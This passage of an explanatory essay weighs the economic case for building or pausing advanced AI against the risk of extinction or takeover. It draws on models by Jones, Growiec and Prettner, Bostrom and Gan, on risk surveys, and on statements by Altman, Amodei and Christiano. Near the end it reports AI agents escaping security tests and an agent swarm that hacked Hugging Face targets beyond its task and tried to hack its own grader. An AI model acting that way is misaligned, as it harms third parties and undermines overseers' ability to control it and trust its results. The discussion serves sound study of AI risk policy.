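They also consider disasters that come later. An AI might serve people well for decades and then cause harm because its goals no longer suit new circumstances and nobody can correct them. If extinction were certain to follow eventually, their planner would accept AI only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the risk kept rising as consumption grew, the planner would never accept AI.

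The figure of 0.28 per cent is far below Jones's results, even though Growiec and Prettner assume faster growth. The difference comes mainly from how they value life. In their formula, a life at bare subsistence is worth nothing, and their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. That would be right only if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar a year. This ratio puts people today at 99.5 per cent of the ceiling, so AI can add almost nothing.

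It also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If subsistence is set so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, and Growiec and Prettner's growth rates, discount rate and γ are kept, the break-even risk is about 16 per cent. The 0.28 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that ordinary caution about risk rules out AI. Growiec and Prettner advise "due caution" about using this kind of utility function for extinction.

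### Paying to reduce the risk

If companies are going to build advanced AI anyway, people can still pay to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones also values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American economic output per head. He compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of people.

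How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. Jones's main case assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove a quarter of it. If future generations are given no weight, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for the ten years, even though this reduces the risk only from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

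Because these inputs are guesses, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values of them. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output and was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. For example, spending nothing would be best if the risk in his main case were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

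The case for spending on safety is therefore strong if the spending reduces the risk, but as Gan pointed out, nobody has measured whether it does. Actual spending has been tiny by comparison. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. A hundred times that amount would be less than 0.02 per cent of an American economy of $30 trillion.

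Growiec and Prettner calculate that even a planner with log utility would permanently give up 87.5 per cent of consumption to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. The economy in their calculation grows by 30 per cent a year, so consumption grows eightfold in about seven years, and the sacrifice would keep it about seven years behind where it would otherwise have been.

### What people think the risk is

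In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, then said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers the current risk low and was talking about a future without proper safeguards.

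A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, the lower of Jones's two hazard rates. By his stopping rule, an AI that dangerous is worth running only if it raises consumption by more than 6 per cent a year, three times as fast as American incomes have grown over the past 150 years. If the 10 per cent risk is instead taken as a single gamble, it is too high for faster growth alone if γ is 2 or 3, almost exactly at the break-even point if γ is 1.5, and acceptable with log utility. If AI doubles people's lifespans, the risk is acceptable at any of these values.

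Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a more urgent warning in Toronto in November. He said there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and that trying to stop them would be as hopeless as one person trying to stop the US military.

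A few days later, Christiano said on a podcast that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that it would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). The interview's page, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), adds that Christiano thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence.

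Christiano's 10 per cent is for an AI takeover, which some or even most people might survive, though he thinks it reasonably likely that many would die. Anyone who compares his figure directly with Jones's results assumes that life under the AI would be worth nothing. If a takeover instead left people with half of *W*, the break-even risk in the example with *W* at 1,000 and *B* at 100 would rise from 9.1 to 16.7 per cent.

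Surveys have produced similar numbers. Katja Grace and colleagues asked more than 2,500 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Jones reports that the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10. The higher median was for a disaster caused by people failing to control AI, and the lower one was for a disaster caused by AI in any way. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so many of the answers were probably not careful estimates. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part.

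People with a good record of predicting world events were much less worried. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median estimate among these "superforecasters" was a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts gave 3 per cent, and months of discussion hardly brought the two groups closer. The individual estimates listed by Growiec and Prettner vary even more, from below 0.01 per cent for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to above 95 per cent for Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI.

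### Why these numbers are weak

Forecasters can't estimate the risk of extinction from advanced AI the way insurers estimate the risk of a house fire, because there are no past cases to count. Forecasters also normally improve by finding out when they were wrong, but nobody would be left to correct one who had wrongly ruled out extinction. Growiec and Prettner quote a warning that forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus may be biased towards optimism because "points won't matter if everybody dies".

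The way researchers ask the question also changes the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, found that ordinary people's median estimate fell from a few per cent to less than one in a million when the question came with examples of very rare events. People often choose 1 or 5 per cent to mean "unlikely". Experts may be biased too. Many people work on AI safety because they were already worried, while those who build AI have a motive to believe they are not endangering everyone.

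Breaking the question into parts doesn't solve the problem. Growiec and Prettner use four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over (*p*₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (*p*₃), and, if they do not, that it goes wrong later and nobody can correct it (*p*₄). The total risk is

*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

Someone who knows nothing and sets each of the four probabilities to 50 per cent gets a total of 19 per cent, which looks like a considered estimate. Setting them all to 30 per cent gives less than 5 per cent, and 70 per cent gives about 45. Nobody has good evidence for choosing among these inputs, yet most of Jones's break-even risks lie between the lowest and highest totals.

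The estimates show that many well-informed people, including some who build AI systems, consider the danger serious, which is enough to justify looking for ways to reduce it. But anyone who accepts or rejects AI because 10 per cent is above or below a calculated threshold is relying on two very uncertain numbers, the estimate and the threshold.

### Objections to the models

Jones, Growiec and Prettner imagine a single planner who wants the best for everyone. In practice, a few company heads and political leaders make the decisions, while everybody shares the risk. Growiec and Prettner suspect these leaders fear risk much less than most people do. In Jones's first model, a company head with log utility would run the AI for 40 years, while customers with a γ of 2 would want to stop after four and a half years.

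Competition can lead even cautious people to take more risk than a planner would. Suppose a company is sure that its rival will build an AI with a 10 per cent risk of causing extinction, and thinks it could build one first with a risk of 8 per cent. The company can then believe that going ahead makes the world safer, even if the benefits justify a risk of only 5 per cent. If its rival reasons the same way, neither stops. The planner's answer is still useful to a government that can regulate both companies. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

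Another objection is that the models treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 10 per cent of people. The two are equally dangerous for any one person. In slides from July 2025, Jones reasoned that each person "dies from cancer or dies from A.I.", so only the total risk matters. But if 10 per cent of people died, the rest could raise children and rebuild, as Europeans did after the Black Death. Jones acknowledges that many people see the two cases differently, and that this could justify accepting less risk.

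The $10 million value of a life has the same limitation. Economists derive such figures from individual choices, such as how much extra pay people demand for dangerous work. A builder who accepts a small risk of falling knows that his family and town will carry on without him, so we can't infer much from his choice about what risk he would accept for all of them at once. Growiec and Prettner cite research that gives an evolutionary reason for treating the two risks differently, since a family line can survive one member's death but not the death of everyone.

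People who hold a person-affecting view, which gives no weight to creating new people, have less reason to distinguish the two cases. For people who care about future generations, the difference can be large. When Jones includes just one future generation, the same size as the present one, the best spending on safety in his main case rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of output.

The most important objection for the asymmetry argument is that the models include the full benefits whenever humanity survives. AI could cause a pandemic that leaves survivors, turn the public against new medicines, or leave most people too poor to buy them. If such harms halve *B* in the example with *W* at 1,000 and *B* at 100, the break-even risk falls from 9.1 to 4.8 per cent. If they exceed 100, AI makes people worse off even when they survive, and no risk of extinction is worth taking.

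This matters most for longer lives, which account for most of the risk that Jones's model can justify when γ is 2 or more. Extending lives will take drug trials, hospitals, public trust and money for treatment, probably for decades. If there is only an even chance that AI halves mortality, the break-even risk with γ at 2 falls from 29 to about 19 per cent. If mortality stays the same, it falls to 4.9 per cent. Faster growth also has to reach ordinary people, because the models assume everyone gets the average gain. A person who loses a job to AI and gets no share of the new wealth faces the same risk of extinction without that gain.

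These break-even risks compare building AI now with never building it. Jones points out that it may be better to wait until people have made AI safer. Waiting would also mean deaths that AI could have prevented, and Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate how many.

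## Whether waiting loses the benefits

About 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI could prevent many of these deaths, each year of delay to make it safer means more lives and welfare lost. This is the strongest reply to the asymmetry argument. A person can agree that a catastrophe would cancel AI's benefits and still object that many people will die waiting for those benefits even if no catastrophe happens.

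Bostrom has written two papers on this cost, 23 years apart, and they point in opposite directions.

### Why delay hardly mattered in 2003

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from the number of people who could one day live beyond Earth. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, has roughly ten trillion stars. If each star could support ten billion people who live for about a century, every second of delay in settling them prevents more than ten trillion possible lives.

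Bostrom argued from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speeding up progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can speed up or slow down technology only by years or decades. Suppose that a good future would last a billion years and that every year of it is equally valuable. A delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of that future, as much as an extra percentage point of extinction risk would lose on average. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk by one point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. By this standard, a pause of a few decades would lose almost none of the future's value.

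The result depends on counting people who do not exist yet. In the same paper, he considered the person-affecting view, which leaves them out. On that view, extinction would cut about 40 years from the life of each person alive, a loss comparable to those from poverty and disease. If technology might let some people alive today live enormously longer, they also have a strong reason to want it soon, because they can benefit only if they are still alive when it arrives. He wrote that someone with this view would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of extinction.

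### Forty years against 1,400

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) weighs a lower risk of extinction against a delay in AI's benefits. It takes the person-affecting view throughout, leaves future generations for later work, and mostly favours speed. Bostrom's 2003 paper reached a different conclusion because it used a different moral standard, and it had already suggested that the choice of standard would change the answer. If the 2026 models counted future generations as the 2003 paper did, a small cut in extinction risk would again outweigh any delay they consider.

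In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never build it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy as long as

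(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

The break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years to only 60, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. It would rise to 67 per cent if those 60 years were twice as good as life today.

The higher figure therefore depends on medicine stopping ageing, just as Jones's highest cutoffs depended on longer lives. If a successful superintelligence had only a 10 per cent chance of stopping ageing, and people otherwise still had 40 years left, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. The break-even risk would then fall to 77 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance, the break-even risk would be 25 per cent.

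Bostrom also allows for people valuing extra years less when they already have many. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Using a typical estimate from health economics, he makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Someone with these preferences would accept at most a 40 per cent chance of death to double their remaining years, so they would refuse the coin flip. But they would accept a 93 per cent chance of death for 1,400 years, because the gain is so large.

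### Surgery and Russian roulette

Some critics of AI companies compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it instead to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months. The operation may kill them immediately, but if it works, they will have many more years in better health.

The two comparisons differ mainly in what happens to a person who refuses. A healthy person who refuses Russian roulette can expect to live for decades, while a heart patient who refuses surgery will soon die. Bostrom thinks that everyone is in the patient's position, because everyone alive today will die without some great advance in medicine.

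The comparison to heart surgery fits individuals well, especially the old and the sick, but not humanity, which has survived the death of every earlier generation. A failed operation kills one patient, whose children live on, but a failed launch of superintelligence could kill the children too. Heart patients also decide for themselves, after hearing how thousands of similar operations went. Nobody has launched a superintelligence before, and a few people would decide for everyone else.

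A patient may also postpone surgery if a better surgeon will soon be available, so the comparison does not always favour going ahead immediately. Bostrom's other models address how long to wait.

### A simplified timing example

This example simplifies Bostrom's calculation. Each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying per year, which corresponds to 40 remaining years on average. Superintelligence would have a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone if launched today. Only a person's chance of living to see a successful launch counts.

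Let *m* be the yearly hazard of death, *p* the current risk from AI, and *k* the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. Waiting a little longer costs *m*(1 − *p*), because a person may die during the wait when a launch would have succeeded. It gains *kp*, the amount by which the risk falls. Waiting therefore pays as long as *kp* is greater than *m*(1 − *p*), which is the same as

*p* > *m*/(*m* + *k*).

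If the risk falls by 30 per cent a year, *k* is about 0.36 and the threshold is 6.5 per cent. The risk takes about three years to fall from 20 per cent to that threshold. Waiting those three years raises a person's chance of living to a successful launch from 80 to 86 per cent.

If the risk falls by only 5 per cent a year, *k* is about 0.05 and the threshold is 33 per cent. The risk is already below that, so people should launch at once. Waiting three years would reduce the chance of success from 80 to 77 per cent, because more people would die during the wait than the extra safety would save.

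Bostrom's full formula counts years of life before and after the launch. It gives the following waits:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

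The best wait is short when safety research is very fast, because most of the work is soon done. It can also be short when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Launching at the best time can still be extremely dangerous. If the risk that everyone dies starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch under the formula is after nine years, when the risk is still 32 per cent.

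Bostrom then discounts future years of life. At 3 per cent a year, the wait in that case grows from nine years to 15, because the extra centuries of life count for less while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. If life after the launch would be much better than life today, discounting can instead shorten the wait by making people impatient for the better life. In the simplified example with a risk that falls by 30 per cent a year, discounting cuts the wait from three years to about one.

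### Who dies during the wait

The models overstate how many people die during a short delay. Like Jones, Bostrom assumes that people of every age are equally likely to die, and he sets the rate at 2.5 per cent a year. The actual rate is about 0.76 per cent, since 170,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people die each day, or about 62 million a year. Most people alive today will die decades from now.

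The difference can reverse the advice. With a death hazard of 0.76 per cent, the best wait in the simplified example is about six years instead of three if AI risk falls by 30 per cent a year. If the risk falls by 5 per cent a year, it is best to wait about eight and a half years instead of launching at once. These waits are slightly too long, because today's population would age and its death rate would rise.

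The best date also varies from person to person. An 80-year-old in a rich country has about a 6 per cent chance of dying within a year, and a 40-year-old about 0.2 per cent. If AI risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 30 per cent a year, the older person should want to wait about 11 months and the younger one about ten years. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members would then choose an earlier date.

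Medical progress that does not need superintelligence would weaken this case for speed. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that ageing will slow by 90 per cent within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a much safer superintelligence and face a smaller risk of death than ten years of waiting would bring today. The specialised medical AI that Javorsky recommended to Harris could therefore save lives directly and reduce the harm of waiting for superintelligence.

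### Reaching the capability quickly and then pausing

Safety research may progress faster at some stages than at others. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work. Once they have a superintelligent system, they can test it, look inside it and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very fast progress for the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

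If so, the most valuable time to pause is after developers have built the system but before they deploy it fully. In Bostrom's models, it is often best to pause for a few months or years at that point. In some of them, it is also best to reach that point sooner than would otherwise happen, so that researchers can begin the most productive work.

He doesn't think people should fix the length of the pause in advance. In one version of the model, researchers test the system each time they have cut its risk by a fifth. A system with a 20 per cent risk fails the test 20 per cent of the time, so a single result is weak evidence, but repeated failures are a good reason to keep waiting. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

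Gan compares pauses at different times in an 18-month period. The period begins when AI can do all of software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. In Gan's scenario, AI development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of causing a permanent loss of control. A 12-month pause at the beginning, with the computing power for AI development moved to safety research, lowers that chance to 15 per cent.

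In Gan's calculations, starting the pause much later is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and what researchers learned from weaker models goes out of date. If productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best pause starts in the tenth month and leaves a 27 per cent risk, compared with 30 per cent for a pause at the beginning. This gives Bostrom's advice some support, but the gain is small and the best date is still well before the end of the period.

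Bostrom's and Gan's models differ in what can go wrong during a pause. In Bostrom's main models, the catastrophe happens at launch, so a finished system waiting in a laboratory does no harm. In Gan's model, a dangerous system can cause a catastrophe as long as it is running, so a late pause keeps people exposed to it. The AI agents that got out of security tests in 2026 make Gan's assumption more plausible, at least for systems that researchers cannot isolate completely.

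### Objections to Bostrom's models

The 97 per cent figure assumes that everyone alive would receive the treatments. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 176 years, and a 77 per cent risk would break even on average. But the other nine in ten would be risking their lives without getting the treatments. A treatment can exist for years before most of the people who need it can get it, as HIV drugs did in Africa.

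Bostrom has replied to critics that the simple model shows only when launching superintelligence would raise average life expectancy, and that he did not mean a 97 per cent risk was acceptable. He also said that his later models account for some of what it leaves out, including differences between people. Those differences affect when each person should want the launch, but the paper leaves open most questions about who would receive the gains. The argument that poor people should want superintelligence soon is convincing only if superintelligence would help them.

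Another objection is that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Bostrom considers a grandparent who would accept a later launch for the sake of a grandchild. He replies that younger people also love their parents and grandparents, who need the treatments sooner, so the two kinds of concern roughly cancel out. But his reply covers only people already alive, and many people also want humanity to continue after them.

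Bostrom has replied that the person-affecting view is only part of his final moral position, but is worth studying separately. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but neglecting future people is different from accepting a large risk that there will be none.

Even a modest concern for humanity's future changes the results. In the earlier case, where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, launching after nine years gives an average life expectancy of about 774 years. If people were willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 32 to 16 per cent.

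In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström made a harsher criticism. He called the person-affecting view "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for speed and then say that he does not personally recommend it. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for which question they answer first, particularly if a catastrophe might happen before anyone answers the other one. Bostrom does write that his analysis supports no particular policy, but his paper also advises moving quickly, and policymakers may remember that advice better than the qualification.

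Häggström also believes that most people would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He gives no survey evidence, and people who are dying might answer differently. His main demand is that a solid majority of the world's population consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and it does not depend on this guess. He does not ask for unanimity, because that would amount to a ban.

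Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. This is a serious omission in the surgery comparison, since even an operation that would almost certainly help a patient normally requires their agreement. Putting the decision to a vote would take it away from the few companies that now make it, though a healthy majority could still choose a delay that a dying minority would never accept.

### Learning about the damage first

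People may also wait to find out how dangerous a technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, and some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. For example, they suggest that schools might be unable to stop students using chatbots, even after discovering that the chatbots harm learning.

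Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology will ever cause one. In one numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology will cause a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. After 20 years without one, the probability has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. It is therefore best to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, then in the others as confidence in its safety grows.

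In this example, the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and half of the industries that adopt the new one cannot go back after a disaster. The best plan takes about 40 years to bring the new technology to every industry if it improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and if output will grow very fast for a long time, starting a few years late loses only a small part of the total. This result applies when the damage would exceed what the technology produces. If the damage would be smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

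This model measures benefits as economic output and assumes a household that lives forever, so it leaves out the loss that matters most to Bostrom, the deaths of people waiting for a cure. Its case for waiting is stronger for office software than for a medicine that would save people who have only a year to live.

In the model, companies adopt the new technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. Governments could tax its use more heavily in riskier industries, or ban it in the riskiest ones until a disaster looks unlikely. Under such a rule, clinics might use AI to read scans many years before anyone could use it to run a power grid.

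Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how widely they use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that if people learn about harms only by using AI, faster adoption can be better because it reveals problems sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess before people use AI in the real world.

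Gans's argument is persuasive for harms that are gradual and reversible. A school that sees its students learning less can change how it uses AI. People cannot learn from an extinction, though, and they might notice a gradual loss of political power only after they could no longer do much about it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people something, and suggest that trying a technology in a few industries could be worthwhile.

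*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents a model in which people learn both from more powerful systems and from the passage of time, and in which going slowly preserves the option of stopping later. The paper recommends a speed limit that regulators adjust as they learn more. It also argues that the 2023 call for a pause now seems premature, because the more powerful systems that followed have caused no significant harm and researchers have learned a great deal from them. But that judgment relies on hindsight, and a risk may have been too large to take even if no harm resulted.

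### When delay preserves a benefit and when it only postpones it

If new AI medicines would save a million lives a year, delaying them by a year would result in a million deaths. The delay would save as many lives on average if it lowered the probability of a pandemic that kills 100 million people by 1 percentage point, or the probability of human extinction by about one in 8,000. If AI could prevent all 62 million deaths that occur each year, a one-year delay would have to lower the probability of extinction by about three-quarters of a percentage point. These figures include only people alive today, so anyone who also values future generations would accept a smaller reduction in the risk of extinction.

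A delay that reduces no danger only postpones the benefit. If a government held back breast-screening software for a year, doctors would find some women's cancers later, and the risk of losing control of superintelligence would stay the same. Delay is much easier to justify for a system whose own capabilities create the danger, provided people use the time to reduce that danger. Amodei has argued that slower progress could give safety researchers another year or two.

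Extra time can make people less safe. In one of Gan's examples, developers must reserve most of their computing power for customers and safety research, which lengthens the 18-month period to 30 months. If the safety research is useless, the extra year raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people live with dangerous systems for longer.

The result also depends on what rivals do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a race between a leader and a follower that has an 80 per cent chance of ending in a global catastrophe. If both sides stop for two years and keep to the agreement, the probability falls to 6.7 per cent. If only the leader stops, it has at most a year before the follower overtakes it, and the probability falls to 29 per cent. A longer race is more dangerous, with a probability of 87 per cent if neither side stops, 26 per cent if both do and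 49 per cent if only the leader does. The precise numbers rest on uncertain assumptions, but they are some evidence that even a pause by one side could help if it ends before the other side overtakes.

An agreement can also become harder to maintain the longer it lasts. In the same model, knowledge keeps spreading during the pause, so a follower that starts 12 months from catching up is less than six months away after two years. The leader then has much less time to respond if the follower breaks the agreement.

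Bostrom thinks a pause by a leading company has the fewest side effects, because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But the leading companies are at most months apart, so such a pause would probably be short. A government could impose a longer one, but if it exempted national security, the work might move into secret military programmes. An international ban could last longer still, though it would need strict inspections to stop countries from cheating.

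Some pauses could leave the world in more danger than before. If chips and algorithms keep improving while developers are banned from training stronger models, AI could advance suddenly when the ban ends, and people would have had no practice with the intermediate systems. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people unwilling to accept another when they need it. A temporary ban could also become permanent if each new government finds a reason to extend it, and people would then never get the benefits they had agreed to wait for.

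## How the trade-off is argued in public

Politicians and company heads rarely mention break-even risks when they argue about AI. They say that the good outweighs the bad, that slowing down causes deaths, or that somebody else should decide. Each claim depends on an assumption that the speaker usually leaves out. Most of the speakers also have money, votes or a reputation at stake, which is a reason to check their claims but not to assume they are false.

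### Accepting some harm

In October 2026, an interviewer for Politico's podcast *Decoded* asked Sam Altman how OpenAI's view of AI rules differed from Anthropic's. Altman answered that people should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits, according to *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He would not give up wide access to AI in return for a promise of no major hacks, scams or misuse, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with it.

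In the same interview, Altman said people should accept risks that are bounded and understood, but not "the really catastrophic risk". *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risks Altman considered unacceptable included a serious loss of control to AI.

Critics reacted mainly to the first half of Altman's message. *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* (Forster, 2026), in the Daily Beast, called the message "chilling", and the headline of Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) said that Altman had sparked horror. The timing did not help him, because OpenAI's models had carried out more than one unauthorised hack that summer, including one on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

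Altman's overall position is ordinary. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, yet hardly anyone wants to ban cars. A government that demanded zero scams would also have to ban telephones. Altman accepts much of the asymmetry argument, since he separates harms that people can tolerate from harms that would end the benefits. He and Harris disagree mostly about how close the second kind of harm is and how much to restrict AI because of it.

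His comparison of good and bad uses is weaker, because it leaves out how much good or harm each use does. Suppose people use AI well a thousand times for every misuse. If each good use is worth $10 and each misuse costs $1 million, one misuse costs a hundred times what the thousand good uses are worth. The victims of a scam may also get none of the benefits that are supposed to make up for it.

Altman also has to assume that people can tell a bounded risk from a catastrophic one before they accept it. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so by his standard it might count as a harm worth accepting. Amodei thinks similar behaviour by more capable systems could have been catastrophic. If he is right, a company that accepts harms like this one may get little warning before similar behaviour causes a catastrophe.

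Altman said that restricting AI too severely is another way for things to go "horribly wrong", because it denies people power over their own future. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that he had made a similar point in August, when he told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI. OpenAI earns money from wide access, so Altman has a financial interest in this argument. But Harris, who doesn't sell AI, fears the same concentration of power.

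Altman told Politico that some people think AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and share out the gains. He called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off". An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company's proposed rules apply only to frontier models, the most advanced ones. That should reassure people who fear losing the AI they already use. It is less reassuring about who would control the strongest systems, since the rules would cover those. Still, requiring every company to pass a safety test is very different from giving the technology to one of them.

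OpenAI supports some regulation. In August it backed a California law that requires AI companies to publish a plan for limiting catastrophic risks and to report any loss of control of a model. It also asked that the law cover the monitoring of models during development.

### Slowing down to keep the benefits

Three weeks before that interview, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked the whole industry to slow down. He begins *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) with the benefits, writing that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself survived an early-stage cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago.

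He then gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI. He says this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026 and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the program that graded its performance. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one person's forecast, though he has seen more of these systems than most people have. He adds that other companies,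 including his own, have had similar but less severe incidents.

"Pacing" does not mean a halt. Amodei wants companies to keep training models but to take enough time to make each one safe, with outsiders confirming that they have done so. He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company lets a team of outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
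2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they improve their models, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, in ways that let each side check on the other.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers could make good use of extra time. He also wants the time for public debate.

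In a second essay two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully companies build AI and how societies govern it. He objected to the usual question of whether the benefits are worth the risks because it treats building AI like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the question is how to build AI as well as whether to.

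In the earlier example, the present world is worth 1,000 and AI's benefits are worth 100. Careless development with a 10 per cent risk of extinction has an expected value of 990, which is less than 1,000, so AI is not worth building. If careful development cuts the risk to 1 per cent, the expected value rises to 1,089. Even if the extra care reduces the benefits by a tenth, it is still 1,079. But if the most careful company could reduce the risk only to 9.5 per cent, AI would still not be worth building.

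Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He adds that Amodei has to believe it, because only that belief justifies Anthropic's strategy of building powerful AI to set a good example. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but he doubts that the same methods will be enough for superintelligence. He also thinks Anthropic's good example speeds up the race. Amodei acknowledges this, writing that being ahead gives his company more influence over its rivals' behaviour but also speeds up the field.

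The November essay sets out five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a release, and even training or internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
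3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, a company might have to wait before it uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.
5. The law moderates how fast AI advances across the industry.

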